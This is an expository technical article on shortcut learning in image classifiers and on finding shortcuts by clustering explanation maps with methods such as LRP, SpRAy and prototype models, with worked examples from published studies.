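# Finding and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Classifiers by Clustering Their Explanations

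## Shortcut learning and explanations of single predictions

Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier reaches the right answer through a feature that merely accompanies that answer in its data. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "car" for a photograph. Developers usually judge it by the share of held-out examples it gets right, which can be high even when the classifier relies on such a feature. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that an image classifier with excellent accuracy on a standard benchmark recognised horses mainly by a copyright notice in the corner of about one fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted the notice onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

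Researchers look for such faults by computing an explanation for every prediction, usually a score for each part of the input. A dataset yields thousands of explanations, so an algorithm groups similar ones into clusters and a person examines each cluster. The best-known such procedure is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), from the same 2019 paper.

### What counts as a shortcut

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error of the network's predictions on a set of labelled images. This method is called empirical risk minimisation, and the error it minimises does not depend on why a prediction is right.

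A core feature is part of what the class label means, such as the horse in a photograph labeled "horse". A shortcut feature predicts the label in the available data but is not part of its meaning. It is also called a spurious feature, a confounder, an artifact or a Clever Hans feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to reconcile these vocabularies, uses the example of sorting bird photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label, but a landbird photographed over a lake is still a landbird. Which feature is core depends on the task. If the same photographs were sorted by habitat, the water would be the core feature and the bird would be the shortcut.

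The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from those that exist only in a particular dataset. An example of the second kind would be a dataset in which every waterbird picture happened to carry one photographer's signature. More careful sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic, until an investigation in 1907 showed that he was reading his examiner's body language. Machine learning researchers use his name for classifiers that reach the right answer through a shortcut.

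### How 98% accuracy can mean 50%

For example, a dataset could contain 1,000 bird photographs, half of landbirds and half of waterbirds. Each image has a class label (landbird or waterbird) and a shortcut label, which is 1 if the background shows water and 0 if it does not. Images that share both labels form a group, so two classes and one shortcut give four groups. A rule could classify these images using only the background.

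| Group | Images | Correct under the background rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 490 | 490 |
| Landbird, water | 10 | 0 |
| Waterbird, land | 10 | 0 |
| Waterbird, water | 490 | 490 |

The rule classifies 980 of 1,000 images correctly, or 98%. Its 20 errors are the two groups of ten, called minority groups because the usual link between shortcut and class does not hold in them. Average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%, the same as random guessing. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is 0%. The rule's ordinary accuracy would also fall to 50% on a test set with equally large groups.

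Delzer and Bender (2026) chose these proportions for one version of their test datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They put 800 images into training and 200 into validation, the held-out set that developers use to choose between models. Each minority group then has 8 training images and 2 validation images.

Such a validation set hides the fault because its backgrounds also predict the labels. The background rule scores 196 out of 200, while a network that ignores the background and identifies the bird correctly 95% of the time in every group would score about 190. A developer who picks the higher score therefore rejects the better model. Training accuracy doesn't reveal the fault either. As Delzer and Bender point out, a large network can memorise its few minority images and reach a perfect training score, but still fail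 on new images of the same sort.

Computing accuracy by group would expose the problem, but this requires shortcut labels, and a developer who has them already suspects the shortcut. Even with labels, two images are too few to estimate a group's accuracy reliably. The measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a network that classifies 80% of a minority group correctly will still misclassify at least one of the two images 36% of the time.

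The medical cases that Delzer and Bender collect follow the same pattern. One network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals, which also had different rates of pneumonia among their patients. The network would still have appeared accurate on test images from those same hospitals.

### Why networks favour simple cues

In the bird example, a rule based on the bird itself could get all 1,000 training images right, while the background rule gets 980, so the core feature gives a slightly lower average error. Yet networks often end up relying on the background. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple functions before complicated ones.

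Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how simple a feature is by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. They then built datasets in which several features predict the label. In one, each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck, so either half is enough to tell the classes apart. To learn which half a network used, they shuffled one half across the test images so that it no longer matched the label. The network separated the classes no better than chance when the digits were shuffled, but just as well as before when the vehicles were.

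The bias persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In a synthetic dataset with noise in the simplest feature, networks could reach at most 95% accuracy using that feature alone and 100% using the complex ones, but they still relied on the simplest. This was not corrected by combining several networks or by adversarial training, which trains on deliberately altered inputs.

These were designed datasets, and later work makes the preference depend on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. A candidate model p costs

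L(p) + N · D(p) bits,

where L(p) is the length of the model's own description, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions make necessary. The first term is paid once, the second for every example. A complex core rule therefore beats a simple shortcut only when

N > (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core).

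In the bird example, the background matches the label in 98% of images, which leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty per image, or 141 bits over 1,000 images. An ideal learner of this kind would switch to a perfect bird rule only if that rule took fewer than 141 additional bits to describe. If the background matched the label in only 90% of images, the limit would be about 469 bits. Nobody can calculate a real network's description length this precisely, so these figures only illustrate that a more reliable shortcut takes more data to overcome.

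Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits, where colour was the easy cue and shape the true one, and report that networks moved between features along the path the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that a classifier with enough data can benefit from learning very complicated cues specific to one source, such as a long list of watermark patterns, and that more data then makes it less robust.

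It also matters whether a biased network has failed to learn the core feature or has learned it but gives more weight to the shortcut. Shah and colleagues found networks entirely insensitive to the complex feature. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) studies cases where the simple feature works only for some subgroups and the complex features keep predictive power. It also cites earlier work that recovered core features from biased networks by retraining only the last layer. Data with 20 exceptions in 1,000 lie somewhere between these cases, though a network could memorise so few exceptions.

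*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews a large literature that credits simplicity bias for neural networks' good generalisation, and treats its role as varying between kinds of image task. In tissue imaging, for example, *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) reports that networks for conventionally stained slides and networks for infrared images both relied heavily on colour and coarse structure for easy samples. On harder samples, the networks for stained slides shifted towards texture and fine detail, while those for infrared images shifted weakly or not at all.

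### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Accuracy figures cannot show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut or a core feature unless someone has labelled the shortcut. An attribution map instead gives each input element a score for its contribution to one prediction. For an image, the scores form a heatmap.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the method behind SpRAy. It begins with the network's score for a class, say "horse", and treats that number as relevance to hand back through the layers until it reaches the pixels. At each step unit i in the lower layer receives

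R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij / Σ_i′ a_i′ w_i′j ) · R_j.

Here a_i is the output of unit i, w_ij is the weight on its connection to unit j in the layer above, and R_j is the relevance already assigned to j. The fraction is i's share of the total input to j during the prediction. The outer sum adds up the relevance i receives from all the units it feeds.

For example, a unit might have inputs 2 and 1, with weights 1 and 3 and no bias (a constant that some units add to their sum). The contributions are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 3 = 3, so the output is 5. If the unit receives relevance 5, it passes 2 to the first input and 3 to the second. The second input gets more, even though it is smaller, because its weight is larger. If the unit received relevance 10, it would pass 4 to the first input and 6 to the second.

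Since the shares at every unit add up to 1, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to the network's output, Σ_p R_p = f(x). *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) likens this conservation property to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. It lets us add up the relevance inside a region to find that region's share of the output. If the "horse" score is 8 and the relevance of the source tag's pixels adds up to 6, the tag accounts for three quarters of the score by this method.

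The basic rule produces very large scores when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 2 and −1.9, which add up to 0.1, and has a relevance of 1 to distribute. The inputs then get scores of 20 and −19, which still add up to 1 but appear on the map as two large opposing values. Practitioners therefore use variants of the rule. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator, which reduces the scores but loses a little relevance. Another variant counts only positive contributions, and the γ-rule gives them more weight without discarding the rest. Two people who apply LRP to the same prediction may get different maps because they used different variants.

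If a rule keeps negative scores, they show which parts of an image count against a class. Delzer and Bender trained a network to separate smiling from unsmiling faces after adding a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling ones. For one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the map showed that the mouth supported "not smiling" and the watermark counted against it.

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is quicker to compute. It takes one late layer of the network and measures how strongly the class score responds, on average, to each of that layer's channels (its separate feature maps). It then sums the channels, weighted by those responses, keeps only the positive part, which discards evidence against the class, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map is coarse, often only 7 by 7 cells before it is enlarged, and its values do not add up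 to the output.

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) uses LRP's backward pass but sends relevance only through selected channels. If one channel responds to mouths and another to watermarks, the analyst gets a separate map for each. This assumes that channels in deep layers correspond to concepts people can name, which is often roughly true but never certain. CRP and deeper-layer scores help most with shortcuts that don't occupy a separate region of the image. In one of Delzer and Bender's datasets, tissue slides from one hospital have a pink cast and those from the other have a purple one. The colour covers the same pixels as the cells, so a pixel map can hardly separate the two.

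### What one map leaves open

A map describes one prediction on one image. If the image lacks the shortcut feature, the map cannot show that the classifier relies on that feature in images that have it. About four fifths of the horse pictures had no source tag. Someone who checked ten of them at random would have about an 11% chance of seeing no tags, and might then conclude that the classifier had learned to recognize horses.

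The chance of finding a shortcut this way depends on how common the shortcut is. A reader would notice the water in the bird example almost at once. If a mark appeared on 2% of a class's images, someone who read fifty random maps from that class would miss it about 36% of the time.

Investigators can miss a shortcut even when it is not rare. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared their tag-reliant classifier with a deep neural network, whose maps for horse pictures looked sound because they highlighted the horse and rider. The researchers had inspected the network's maps by hand for all 20 classes of the benchmark without noticing anything wrong. Clustering then showed that the network recognised many aeroplanes by the padding added at the image border to make pictures square, which in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue sky. Anders and Weber's group attribute part of the difficulty to the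 investigator, whose attention and domain knowledge limit what they can discover by reading maps.

Maps of the same prediction can also disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. They trace much of this disagreement to choices built into each method that users rarely see, such as the baseline that stands for an absent feature or the rule for distributing relevance. They also warn against reading most maps causally. Testing whether the prediction would change without the tag requires an altered image, such as a counterfactual, a version changed just enough to flip the prediction.

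### Manipulated maps

A more serious finding is that maps can change almost arbitrarily while predictions stay the same. There are two ways to cause this, and each needs a different defence.

The first alters the image. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) chose a target map, often from a different picture, and searched for a barely visible change to the input that would reproduce it. A picture of a dog could then end up with the map of a cat. The search minimised the distance between the new map and the target, plus a penalty for any change in the network's output. They attacked six explanation methods, including LRP, with 100 images each. Every image kept its classification, and the output typically changed by about a thousandth.

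They explain the cause geometrically. A gradient map records the slope of the network's output, and the output surface of a typical network is full of kinks, so a tiny change to the input can leave the output unchanged but sharply change the direction of the slope. They proved that the sharpness of the kinks limits how much the map can change, and therefore computed the explanation on a copy of the network with the kinks smoothed out. This recovered the original maps, and the smoothed maps were considerably harder to attack, even for someone who knew about the smoothing.

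The second way alters the classifier instead of the images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) illustrates it with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. The expression 0.4 × income − tax is then zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. An explanation based on these weights makes gender look negligible, although the bank still discriminates as much as before.

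The general theorem has the same structure. Real images vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels, and training constrains a network's gradients only along those directions. The mean squared difference between the manipulated map and any chosen target, suitably scaled, is therefore at most d/D, where d is the number of directions in which the data vary and D is the number of input values. If colour images of 224 by 224 pixels varied along 1,000 directions, that limit would be below 0.7%. The paper's remedy is to project each map onto the directions in which the data vary, which makes manipulation much harder if those directions can be estimated.

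Smoothing gradients does not seem to be enough to keep explanations reliable when a classifier has been altered. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) added a training term that pushed a classifier's input gradients towards a meaningless patch in the top left corner of the image without changing its accuracy. The term targeted only plain gradients, but the maps from Grad-CAM and from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, also became uninterpretable.

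Researchers are still working on defences and have not settled on one. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues that replacing the kinked units can lower performance and that explicit penalties scale badly. It instead seeks steadier maps through the ordinary training process.

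How much these attacks matter depends on who supplies the classifier. A hospital that trains its own network on its own slides has no adversary, so the attacks give it little reason to distrust every map. An outside auditor has much more reason for distrust when the finished model comes from a company with something to hide. The problem also affects honest developers who try to correct a network by penalising relevance in the wrong places. Anders and colleagues note in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that training can satisfy such a penalty by changing the map while the network goes on using the shortcut.

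## Grouping explanations into decision strategies

A decision strategy is a recurring way of reaching a prediction, and it appears in the data as a set of samples with similar attribution maps. If a classifier recognises some horse images by the animal and others by a source tag, the maps of its "horse" predictions should fall into at least two sets. SpRAy uses spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that groups items by their pairwise similarities, to look for these sets.

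### Building the similarity graph

The analyst chooses one class and, for each of its images, computes a map that explains that class's score. If the images came from several classes, the clusters would tend to match the classes.

The next step is to shrink the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each map into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell, which reduces a map of any size to 400 numbers. This makes the maps faster to compare and less sensitive to small shifts in a feature's position. Grids with 5, 10 and 50 cells per side gave qualitatively the same results. Analysts often add up the three colour channels as well, but this can erase a shortcut that consists of colour, so Anders and colleagues kept the channels separate when they tested the method on coloured digits.

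The similarity between maps i and j is

s_ij = exp(−||h_i − h_j||² / 2σ²).

Here h_i is the list of numbers for map i, ||h_i − h_j||² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Identical maps have similarity 1, and maps much further apart than σ have a similarity close to 0. The maps form a graph, with each map as a node and each similarity as the weight of an edge.

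The analyst usually keeps only the edges between near neighbours and sets the rest to zero. Delzer and Bender describe this version with the formula above. Lapuschkin's group used a simpler version, in which an edge has weight 1 if either map is among the other's k nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. They set k to the logarithm of the number of maps, which is about 6 for 500 images. Weighting the edges by distance changed their results very little.

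For example, suppose the grid has only two cells, one for the corner with the source tag and one for the centre with the horse. Four maps have the following shares of relevance in the corner and the centre:

- map 1: (0.9, 0.1)
- map 2: (0.8, 0.2)
- map 3: (0.2, 0.8)
- map 4: (0.1, 0.9)

The squared distance between maps 1 and 2 is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With σ = 0.2, their similarity is exp(−0.02 / 0.08), or about 0.78, and maps 3 and 4 are equally similar. The closest maps from different pairs are 2 and 3, with a squared distance of 0.72 and a similarity of about 0.0001. Each map has a similarity of 1 with itself.

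### Counting the clusters

A person can see two pairs here, but with hundreds of maps and 400 cells the number of clusters is not obvious. SpRAy estimates it from the graph Laplacian,

L = I − D⁻¹S,

where S is the table of similarities, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix whose entry d_i is the sum of row i of S.

L acts on a list of numbers, one for each map. Multiplying the list by D⁻¹S replaces each number with an average over all maps, weighted by their similarity to that map, and L subtracts this average from the original number. If the graph consists of separate groups and all maps in a group have the same number, the averaging changes nothing and L gives zero everywhere. There is one independent such list for each group. The eigenvalues of L are the factors by which it rescales certain lists, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups.

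In the example, each row of S adds up to about 1.78, so the average for map 1 gives weight 1/1.78 = 0.56 to map 1 itself and 0.44 to map 2. If both maps have the same number, averaging leaves it unchanged and L returns 0, so the eigenvalue is 0. If they have 1 and −1, the average for map 1 is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12, and L returns 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 times the original number. The other pair gives the same two eigenvalues, so the four are about 0, 0, 0.88 and 0.88. The jump after the second eigenvalue is the eigengap, and it indicates two clusters.

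Real groups of maps overlap, so the low eigenvalues are only close to zero. Lapuschkin and his co-authors illustrate this with samples from four bell curves centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. When the curves have a standard deviation of 0.2, four eigenvalues are exactly zero. At 0.4 they are no longer all zero, but the gap after the fourth is still clear. At 0.8 the curves overlap so much that there is no distinct gap. The gap also depends on the width σ. With σ = 1 in the four-map example, the eigenvalues would be about 0, 0.76, 1.00 and 1.00, and the largest gap would suggest a single cluster.

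The PASCAL VOC study used a symmetric version of the Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2), which has the same eigenvalues. Both versions correct for how strongly each map is connected, so eigenvalues can be compared across classes with different numbers of images.

The eigenvectors (vectors that L only rescales) also give the maps new coordinates. The analyst takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and makes them the columns of a table. Each row then contains one map's coordinates, and the whole table is the spectral embedding. In the example, the first column is constant and the second separates the pairs, so maps 1 and 2 land at almost exactly (1, 1) and maps 3 and 4 at (1, −1). An ordinary clustering algorithm can then assign the labels. K-means places a chosen number of centres and assigns each point to the nearest one, while DBSCAN joins points in dense regions.

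Running k-means directly on the maps would be simpler. Delzer and Bender note that the 2019 paper gives no explicit reason for the extra steps, and suggest that the shape of the clusters may be one reason. K-means works best with compact, rounded groups. Spectral clustering can also group a long chain of maps in which each resembles the next, even if the maps at the two ends have little in common.

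Finally, the analyst plots the result in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, which try to place similar items close together. The original method applied t-SNE to the similarities between maps. Anders and colleagues instead plot the spectral embedding. They also derive the cluster labels from this embedding, so the groups in the plot closely match the labels. In a simple demonstration by Delzer and Bender, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. The plot had two distinct clusters, one of zeros that the network recognised by colour and one of zeros that it recognised by shape.

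### Four ways to recognise a horse

The 2019 study used the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, which has 9,963 photographs and 20 classes. The classifier that relied on the source tag was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design than deep neural networks. It describes small patches of a greyscale image by their edges and compares them with 256 patch types learned from the training images. It summarises the results for each of eight regions (the whole image, three strips and four quarters), and a linear classifier then classifies the image from a weighted sum of these summaries.

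The Fisher vector classifier's results on horses gave no cause for suspicion. Its average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images of a class above other images, was 80.5%, close to the 81.6% of the deep network in the same study. The gap was much larger over all 20 classes, where the Fisher vector classifier scored 60.0% and the deep network 72.1%.

SpRAy separated the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" maps into four clusters, each representing a strategy. The relevance lay on the horse and rider in one cluster, and on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping in another. In the remaining two, it lay on the source tag, with portrait images in one cluster and landscape images in the other. The tag probably formed two clusters because the analysis fits both formats to the same square grid, which puts the tag in different cells. There were clear gaps after the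 third and fourth eigenvalues. For the deep network's maps of the same images, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected cluster.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the tag by editing images. When they removed it from a horse picture that the Fisher vector classifier had recognised, the classifier no longer detected a horse. The relevance in that corner disappeared, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The deep network's prediction and map did not change. For the reverse test, they added the tag to the picture of the Ferrari. These edits support this interpretation of the cluster much more strongly than the maps do, because only the tag differed between the two versions of each picture.

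Both classifiers detected a larger share of the horses in pictures with hurdles, but according to the maps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles themselves, while the deep network used the horse, photographed from the front in mid-jump, and the rider's knees. Performance figures alone would not have revealed this difference.

The researchers also ranked all 20 classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue, since a value near zero means that the maps almost split into separate groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" came first and "boat" second, with a noticeable gap between these two and the other classes. The boat maps showed that the classifier relied on water in the lower part of the image. The boats themselves counted as evidence against "boat", because they covered the water. When given a picture of a shipwreck on land, the classifier predicted "aeroplane".

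The ranking did not reveal that the Fisher vector classifier also recognised aeroplanes by plain background in the upper half of the image, especially the top left. This was visible on close inspection of the t-SNE plot but less apparent from the eigenvalues.

Lapuschkin's group attribute these strategies partly to the eight regions. Each region has its own summary, so a linear classifier can easily give a large weight to whatever usually appears in one place. The training set was also small and not very varied. The deep network had previously learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so it had features for recognising the animals.

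### The padded aeroplanes

The researchers already knew about the source tag from inspecting maps by hand, so the horse result mainly showed that SpRAy could recover a known shortcut. The aeroplane result was a discovery about the deep network. The researchers had earlier inspected its maps for all 20 classes and found no problem.

The researchers scaled each image to 256 pixels on its longer side, padded it to a square by repeating the pixels at the edge, and then cut out the central 227 by 227 pixels. The padding added bands of plain sky to the top and bottom of wide photographs of aeroplanes in flight. For "aeroplane", the deep network's maps had several large gaps among the lowest eigenvalues, and one small cluster contained maps with high relevance along these bands.

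To test whether the bands affected the prediction, the researchers made the aeroplane pictures square in five other ways. They mirrored the image at its edges, cropped it, or filled the space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All five lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour. Noise also removed the relevance from the border but barely changed the map of the picture itself.

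A second test used all the pictures not labelled "aeroplane". Plain bands of a suitable colour raised their "aeroplane" scores, and mirroring, cropping or noise lowered them. Plain bands had a stronger effect on the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which are padded at the top and bottom, than on the roughly 900 portrait pictures, which are padded at the sides. This fits the shortcut, since photographs of aircraft in the sky usually show no rooftops or trees below the aircraft but may show something at the side.

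The researchers conclude that the padding contributed consistently but did not dominate. They had also compared the average positive relevance per pixel outside and inside each object's bounding box, and found that the deep network relied little on the surroundings when classifying aeroplanes.

### Fixed positions and inner layers

The source tag and the padding are easy to find because each appears in nearly the same place in every affected image, and the distance between two pixel maps compares the maps cell by cell.

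Two maps with all their relevance in the same single cell have a squared distance of 0 and a similarity of 1. If the cells differ, the squared distance is 1² + 1² = 2, whether the cells are neighbours or in opposite corners, and with σ = 0.2 the similarity is practically zero. A tag that is always in the bottom left corner would thus produce a tight cluster, while horses that appear all over the frame would produce scattered maps, as would a shortcut that moves around, such as a ball lying somewhere near a dog. Real maps spread their relevance over many cells and a coarse grid softens the effect, but features in fixed positions still cluster more tightly.

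The clusters that Anders and colleagues found in ImageNet with pixel maps fit this account. One of the most clearly separated clusters contained garbage trucks with the same watermark. In the class "carton" they found two watermarks, one in Chinese characters at the centre and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. They also found a cluster of mannequins wearing stoles, with high relevance on the heads. The position of the heads varies more than a watermark's would, and this cluster was less clearly separated from the rest.

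Relevance at an inner layer offers a way around the problem. LRP assigns relevance to every unit on its way back to the pixels, so the analyst can stop at a chosen layer and add up each channel's relevance over all positions:

ν_c = Σ_p R_c(p),

where R_c(p) is the relevance of channel c at position p. The result has one number per channel and no record of location. If a channel responds to balls, its score reflects how much the ball contributed, regardless of where the ball was. Channel scores can also separate features that share the same pixels, such as the cells and the colour cast in the tissue slides, because deeper layers often represent them in different channels.

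Deeper layers do not always separate the clusters better, however. Anders and colleagues ran the analysis on VGG16, a standard image network, at the input and at several inner layers, and used a Fisher separability score to measure how cleanly the clusters separated. "Laptop" and "mountain bike" separated best at the input. The cluster that contributed most for laptops showed the same computer-rendered laptop from one angle on a white background, with different patterns on its lid. For mountain bikes, the pictures in that cluster had a grey border and a watermark. "Swimming trunks" separated best at the fourth layer, where one of the leading clusters showed men's upper bodies. The input may be enough for features with a fixed outline and position, whereas bodies in varying poses need a deeper layer, so analysts have reason to run the clustering at more than one depth.

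Inner-layer scores are also harder to interpret. A list of several hundred channel scores can't be viewed as an image, so the analyst has to look at a cluster's images to infer what they have in common, or compute separate heatmaps for the cluster's most relevant channels.

### Clustering images and activations

Clustering the images themselves would save the extra backward pass needed to compute each image's attribution, but in the PASCAL VOC study it did not expose the classifier's shortcuts. The horse photographs formed one connected group, arranged by colour and composition, and the tag covered too few pixels to affect it. The aeroplane photographs split into aircraft in front of blue sky and aircraft on the ground. This split reflects the content of the photographs, so someone who saw only those groups would have no reason to suspect the padding.

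Clustering images and clustering relevance maps also gave different results for a network playing Breakout, a video game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Lapuschkin and colleagues took 931 moments from a single game. The screen images formed many clusters, each covering a short stretch of the game, as bricks gradually disappeared. The relevance maps formed two or three clusters that matched phases of play. The largest covered the early game, and a clearly separate one covered the end, when the network had opened a tunnel and got the ball above the wall.

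Activations, the outputs of a network's inner units, seem a closer substitute because they show how the network represents an image, though that representation may include features that later layers ignore. Anders and colleagues tested Spectral Signature, an existing activation-based method, on small photographs from CIFAR-10, another image benchmark. In one version of the data, they put a 3 by 3 grey patch on 25% of the aeroplane pictures. In the other, they put the patch on 10% of the pictures and relabelled those as aeroplanes. The second version is a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger that makes the network predict a chosen class.

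The method finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most, and scores each image by how far it lies from the average along that direction. It identified the backdoor images perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.0 (guessing would give 0.5). For the shortcut images, the area was barely above 0.5. An aeroplane with a small patch differs much less from ordinary aeroplanes than a frog labelled "aeroplane" does. The comparison is limited because the method examines only one direction, and clustering the full activations could detect more.

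*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) runs k-means separately on the full activations at each of several chosen layers and describes an image by the sequence of clusters it passes through. In the paper's shortcut experiment, a small network learned to separate cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 pictures. Cats received a red patch and dogs a blue one with 90% probability. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on test images with the same link between colour and animal, but only 54% when the patch colours were random.

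They used two clusters at each of the first three layers and three at the last, which allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 paths. Three of these paths contained all but 3 of the 10,000 images.

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | blue in 4,576 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | red in 4,567 |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

Kroeger and Bindschaedler summarise the paths by weighted purity. A path's purity is the share of its images that belong to its most common class, and weighted purity is the average over all paths, weighted by their size. It was 0.96 on the test images with the colour cue and 0.54 when the colours were random.

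These figures almost equal the network's accuracy on the same images, and purity alone cannot reveal a shortcut, because a network that recognised cats and dogs by their faces would also have pure paths. The patch colours are better evidence. In the two large paths, 93 images are exceptions to their path's usual class, but only 7 are exceptions to its usual patch colour, so the network's internal grouping follows the patch more closely than the animal. To make this comparison, someone must first notice the patches, which is easier when a path's images are laid out side by side.

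Activation clusters are easier to compute, however. K-means scales linearly with the number of images, while Kroeger and Bindschaedler found spectral clustering too computationally demanding for a large vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Their paths also retain much of the information behind a prediction. In a task with five hair colours, a simple model given only the path reproduced 90% of the network's predictions.

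### Prototypes built from concept relevance

Prototype methods combine inner-layer relevance with a more compact summary of each strategy. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, call theirs Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). It treats each channel of a layer as a concept and describes every prediction by the relevance of all these concepts. For each class it then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the predictions as several overlapping clouds of points:

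p(ν) = Σ_i λ_i N(ν; μ_i, Σ_i).

Here ν is the list of concept relevances. Cloud i has a centre μ_i, a shape given by its covariance matrix Σ_i, and a weight λ_i. The weights add up to 1. Each centre is a prototype, a typical way of predicting the class. Since the centre is an average and may not match any real image, the analyst looks at the training image closest to it.

Dreyer and colleagues argue that relevance suits this purpose better than activations because it filters out features that the network detects but doesn't use. They compared the two on eight ImageNet classes of cats and their relatives, and the classes overlapped less in the plot based on relevance. This is indirect evidence that relevance is better for finding shortcuts, which requires separating strategies within one class rather than separating classes.

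Users can also check new predictions against the prototypes. A fitted mixture gives a likelihood for any later prediction, whereas SpRAy's graph covers only the maps used to build it. The difference ν − μ_i between a prediction's relevances and the prototype's shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. Suppose one channel responds to source tags and another to horses, and the two prototypes for "horse" are (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85). A new prediction has relevances of (0.6, 0.4). If both mixture components have the same round shape and equal weight, the prediction belongs to the tag prototype, but with 0.25 less relevance on the tag and 0.25 more on the horse than is typical. A prediction that is unlikely under every prototype counts as an outlier, and the user can treat it with more caution.

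The analyst has to specify the number of clouds. With too few, a rare shortcut may disappear into a larger cloud, as can also happen with k-means.

In standard networks trained on ImageNet, Dreyer's team found prototypes that linked cats to boxes and buckets, dogs to tennis balls, and both lynxes and white wolves to fences. Tennis balls and buckets can appear anywhere in a photograph, so comparing pixel maps could easily fail to group images that share these shortcuts. Other prototypes reflected poor image quality. Channels that responded to blur were relevant for recognising milk cans and ties because many pictures of them had a low resolution.

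Some clusters resulted from wrong labels. The class "tiger cat", meant for a kind of domestic cat, had a prototype showing tigers, and "passenger car", meant for a railway carriage, had one showing buses. In these cases the relevance can lie on the animal or vehicle itself even though the label is wrong.

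## Deciding whether a cluster relies on the object or on a shortcut

Clustering groups similar maps together, and some groups show the classifier relying on the object while others show it relying on a shortcut. An analyst can examine the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC one by one, but the standard version of ImageNet has 1,000, so Anders and colleagues developed a score that ranks classes by how sharply their maps divide into clusters.

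### Which clusters to inspect first

The score, τ, comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which labelled sets of points separate best. It uses each map's coordinates in the spectral embedding and compares two quantities:

S_w = Σ_k Σ_(i in k) (x_i − μ_k)(x_i − μ_k)ᵀ

S_b = Σ_k (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

Here x_i is the row of the embedding that belongs to map i, μ_k is the mean of cluster k, and μ is the mean of all the maps. S_w, the within-cluster scatter, grows when maps lie far from the centre of their own cluster. S_b, the between-cluster scatter, grows when the centres lie far apart. The separability R of a clustering is high if S_b is large compared with S_w along the best directions. Nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, so Anders and colleagues compute R for a whole set of clusterings, for example with 2 to 32 clusters,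 and take the average:

τ = (1/m) Σ_C R(C),

where m is the number of clusterings C.

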